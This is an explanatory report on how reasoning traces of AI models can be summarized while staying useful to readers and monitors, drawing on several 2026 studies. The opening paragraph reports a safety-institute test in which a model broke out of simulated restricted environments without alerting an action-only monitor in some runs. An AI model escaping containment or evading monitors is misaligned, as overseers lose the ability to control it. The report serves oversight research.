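Overseers can monitor a model's actions instead of its reasoning, but this is also becoming harder. AISI asked models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, according to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested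 a prerelease version with safeguards off.

Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them because its reasoning had been compressed, and monitorability improved in all three. They also aim to avoid teaching models to write traces that only look monitorable, but acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee this.

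## Choosing what a condensed view keeps, and testing it

Keeping a summary short may mean choosing between what affected the model's answer, what a reader needs and what an overseer wants to see. The base-16 trace is short enough to show what each choice leaves out.

### Three summaries of one trace

The model had to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, which leaves 19. As a check, the number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), and every whole number in that range has 19 bits.

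Bogdan and colleagues print the first 74 sentences of the model's trace, numbered from 0. The model multiplies five by four in sentence 8, considers whether that always works, and repeats 20 in sentence 11. Its chance of ending with the right answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes finding the decimal value and counting the bits it needs. That chance then rises sharply, and no other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance.

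The paper also lists five sentences that the model wrote when sentence 13 was resampled. Two proposed converting the number, one of them to decimal, and led to the right answer. The other three led to wrong answers, and one of these noted that the first digit is 0110 in binary. For a person, using that fact is the shortest way to get 19. Five examples can't show how often it helps the model, but they show that a fact that is useful to a reader may not be what leads the model to the answer.

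The model reaches 419,430 at sentence 32 and 19 bits at sentence 41. This conflicts with 20, so it repeats the arithmetic and gets 19 again. Sentence 66 gives leading zeros as a possible explanation for the difference, but two sentences later the model returns to 20, and at sentence 71 it still hasn't settled on an answer. Every rollout that continues after the printed sentences ends with 19.

The table gives a possible summary for each purpose.

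| Purpose | Summary |
|---|---|
| Show what moved the model | The model took each digit as four bits, which pointed to 20. It then chose to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there. Answer: 19. |
| Let a reader verify 19 | In decimal, the number is 6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430. This lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), so it has 19 bits. |
| Record the abandoned answer and the doubt | The model first got 20, then got 19 by another method. It rechecked the second method and got 19 again. It suggested that leading zeros explained the difference, but returned to 20 once more before settling on 19. |

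The first summary contains no calculation a reader could check, and it doesn't explain why 20 is wrong. Quoting only sentence 13, the most influential step, would be even less useful because it only proposes a method. Finding that sentence also took 100 rollouts for every sentence in the trace.

The second summary lets a reader confirm the answer but leaves out that the model earlier had a different one. It also doesn't help a reader who took the same shortcut and got 20. A summarizer could add that the leading 6 needs only three bits, but in the printed sentences the model makes only the general point that leading zeros don't count. The addition would be correct and helpful, but it would make the model seem to have understood its mistake better than the trace shows.

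The third summary shows an overseer that the model had trouble reconciling two answers. It leaves out the calculation that determines which one is correct, so a reader might distrust a correct answer without being able to check it.

The three summaries total roughly 100 words, so a product could show all of them for this trace. For a trace with hundreds of steps, showing all three would leave less room for each.

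### Summaries that open onto the trace

One way to avoid choosing what to keep is to let readers open a summary and see the text behind it. *ReTrace* does this for traces from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts consecutive steps into phases, such as a first solution and later checking, divides each phase into smaller groups, and writes a short summary of every phase and group. Readers see the phase summaries first and can click through to the original steps. They can view the trace as nested blocks or as a timeline where longer phases take up more space.

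For the base-16 trace, the top level might show 20 as the first answer and 19 as the answer after checking, with the decimal conversion one or two clicks below.

In the study, 18 people each used plain text and both layouts, with a different problem each time. The table shows medians or counts out of 18 people.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's account of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
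| Found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The evidence is strongest for ease of reading. The blocks significantly reduced workload compared with plain text, and readers rated the timeline significantly easier. Neither layout made readers significantly faster.

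The evidence on comprehension is weaker. With the layouts, people estimated the share of the reasoning spent on checking almost perfectly because the screen displayed it. People did worse with the timeline than with plain text at finding where the model became confident. This may be partly due to how answers were marked. Four people using the layouts chose a much earlier point, within the first solution, which is reasonable if the model had settled on its answer before it began checking.

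The study also can't show whether layered summaries help people catch wrong answers. The problems were easy (one asked for the sum of 48 and half of 48), so almost everyone judged the answers correctly in every format. The layouts added grouping, labels and color as well as summaries, so any of these could have made the traces easier to read.

A product that withholds the trace could offer only the upper layers of such a design. Readers would then lose the original steps, which *ReTrace* includes so they can check the summarizing model's work.

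### Summaries that a model continues from

Some summaries are for the reasoning model itself. A long trace takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained models to summarize their reasoning as they go, delete the original and continue from the summary.

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, prepared a million math examples. They cut each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", treated each piece as an attempt, and had a larger model summarize its outcome in a sentence or two. They then trained models to write in the same pattern, with each attempt followed by its outcome. With one of these models, Llama-Nemotron-8B, they also tested deleting each attempt as soon as the model had written its outcome.

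| Problem set | Attempts kept | Attempts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| GSM8K | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| AMC 23 | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Average of all seven sets | 73.6% | 67.2% |

The largest loss was on AIME 2024, the hardest of the four sets shown, though it was only five problems out of 30. The model did slightly better with both attempts and outcomes than after training on ordinary traces (73.6% compared with 71.0%), so adding outcomes did not cause the losses.

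In the training data, attempts averaged 689 tokens and outcomes 103, which gives the paper's figure of an 85% saving. The saving applies to the text the model keeps in memory. The model still has to write each attempt in full before deleting it, and the experimental software made this slow.

Sarwar and colleagues give two likely reasons for the lower accuracy. The cuts can fall in the middle of a step, and if the outcome misses the point of an attempt, the model can't recover it. In the base-16 trace, their rule would cut at the "Hmm" in sentence 36, partway through working out how many bits 419,430 needs. If the outcome before the cut left out 419,430, the model would have to calculate it again.

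Training can remove the loss in accuracy when a model keeps only summaries of its working. In *Accordion-Thinking*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model imitate examples to learn to summarize its steps. It averaged 47.5% on five sets of math problems when it kept its full working and 42.6% when it kept only the summaries. They then trained it with reinforcement learning while it continued from summaries alone. Its average rose to 52.1%, about the same as the 52.0% for a version trained and tested with its full working.

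The summaries had to be specific for this to work. Models trained on examples from a looser prompt often wrote summaries like "I calculated the result", and their later reasoning failed. That summary omits the result itself, so a reader couldn't use it to check the answer either.

But the model and the reader need only some of the same information. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the right format, so it gave no direct reward for recording an abandoned answer. Yang and colleagues present the summaries as a readable account of the reasoning. Two people checked 20 summaries and found one that left out critical information, and a language model applying a lenient standard for coverage rejected 15 of 1,000. These checks suggest that the summaries were mostly complete, but they don't show whether a reader could use the summaries to catch a wrong answer.

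*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tells its summarizer not to add anything, take the work further or fix apparent mistakes. These three rules would also suit a summary for readers. The instructions also forbid headings, bullet points and phrases that describe the reasoning from outside, such as "the attempt", which makes sense because the solving model will continue the text as its own reasoning. But an outside description helps readers see that the text is not the trace itself.

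Models also reason differently in text meant for users than in their thinking. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two in six models and reports consistent differences in self-talk, checking, backtracking and signposting. For some models, one or two of these features distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy. Asking a model to show its reasoning in the answer therefore can't replace summarizing the trace.

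### Four tests for a summary

The methods in these studies suggest four tests for a displayed summary. The tests are inferences, not an established standard, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

To test a summary, researchers would remove its final answer, give the rest to a second model along with the question, and check whether that model reached the first model's answer. They would repeat the test with the question alone and with the full trace, also without its final answer, and compare the results.

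The answer must be removed from a partial trace before testing whether the trace helps another model. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of stronger models' traces. When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the portion contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the portion contained the answer, so a partial trace can help without giving the answer away.

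The comparison with the question alone matters because the second model may be able to answer correctly without a summary. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the answer appeared in the trace, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the weaker models' prior knowledge. The base-16 problem would be a poor test because a strong model could get 19 from the question alone, and all three summaries would then pass.

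The test also needs traces that end in wrong answers. If the first model had stopped at 20, an accurate summary should make the second model more likely to answer 20. A summary that led it to the correct answer, 19, might have silently fixed the mistake, but a test that counted only correct answers would score this as a success. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) uses a better scoring method. When a model is still wrong after reading another model's reasoning, the paper separates cases where its wrong answer stayed the same from cases where it changed.

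In both studies of deleted working, the model had to continue from its own summaries, which is a version of this test. The studies measured whether its answers were correct, not whether they matched those it would have given with its full working.

Researchers can test a summary by planting an error in the trace and checking whether it remains visible. Suppose they change 24,576 to 26,576 in the base-16 trace and carry the change through to the total, which becomes 421,430. This is still between 2^18 and 2^19, so the answer remains 19 and only the working is wrong. A summary written for verification should reveal the error, because the reader can add up the terms and get a different total. If the summarizer restored 419,430 without noting the change, the reader would not see the error. The other two kinds of summary contain no calculation, so they would hide the error either way.

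The first test can't detect this kind of error because the answer doesn't change. Such errors also occur naturally. On the longest problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested, nearly a third of the correct answers had invalid working.

The person or model looking for the error should not know the correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models look for errors in reasoning traces. Giving them the correct answer raised detection by 30 percentage points when the trace's final answer was wrong, but did not clearly improve it when a flawed trace reached the right answer. In another experiment, giving seven models a false reference answer raised the share of sound traces they flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of those additional cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. They probably noticed that the trace's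 answer differed from the reference and then found a step to blame.

Park and colleagues planted errors in reasoning that people read directly, so their study shows what readers miss but not what a summarizer removes. To test the summarizer, researchers would plant errors in the traces before summarizing them. They would also need summaries of the unaltered traces, to count false alarms and any errors the summarizer introduced.

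Palod and colleagues tested how well readers judge answers when shown a full trace, a summary or the answer alone, but their groups were too small to distinguish the summary's effect from the full trace's. A larger study could also compare different kinds of summary.

A test would need wrong answers as well as right ones, because a format that helps with one could hurt with the other. If the base-16 trace had ended at the wrong answer, 20, a summary written for verification might say that the number has five digits of four bits each, for a total of 20. The multiplication is correct, so a reader who checked only that would accept the answer. A summary of the model's doubts would include its question in sentence 9 about whether the rule always holds, which might prompt the reader to think about the leading digit.

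The problems must be hard enough that readers can't easily judge the answers without help, unlike those in the *ReTrace* study. The layout should also stay the same across conditions. Zhou and colleagues improved error detection by changing the layout of the same steps, so a neatly formatted summary could beat a plain trace because of its formatting alone.

One test would compare how well a monitor detects known misconduct when given only the model's actions, the actions and a summary, or the actions and the full trace. The summary passes if detection is about as good as with the trace. Li and colleagues warn against treating traces, summaries and user-facing explanations as interchangeable evidence, so good results with the trace don't show that its summary is adequate.

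*OwlSight* (2026) includes a stress test close to this one. The test rewrites traces to remove redundant explanation while keeping the answer, the numerical constraints and the steps the reasoning depends on, then gives the shorter versions to a monitor. This applies the argument for short summaries to oversight. The rewriting process checks that the answer and key steps survive, but those checks would not stop it from removing a revealing remark that the answer didn't depend on.

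The closest results come from models trained to write shorter traces. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, some traces became up to 70% shorter, but no model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08 on a test of whether the trace showed that the model had tailored its answer to the user's views. Cues that triggered biased medical judgements became harder to detect, mainly under heavy compression. The loss depended more on how much shorter the traces had become than on their final length.

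This suggests testing summaries at several degrees of compression. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 4,208 tokens, so a 250-word summary would be more than 90% shorter, well beyond the 70% in that study.
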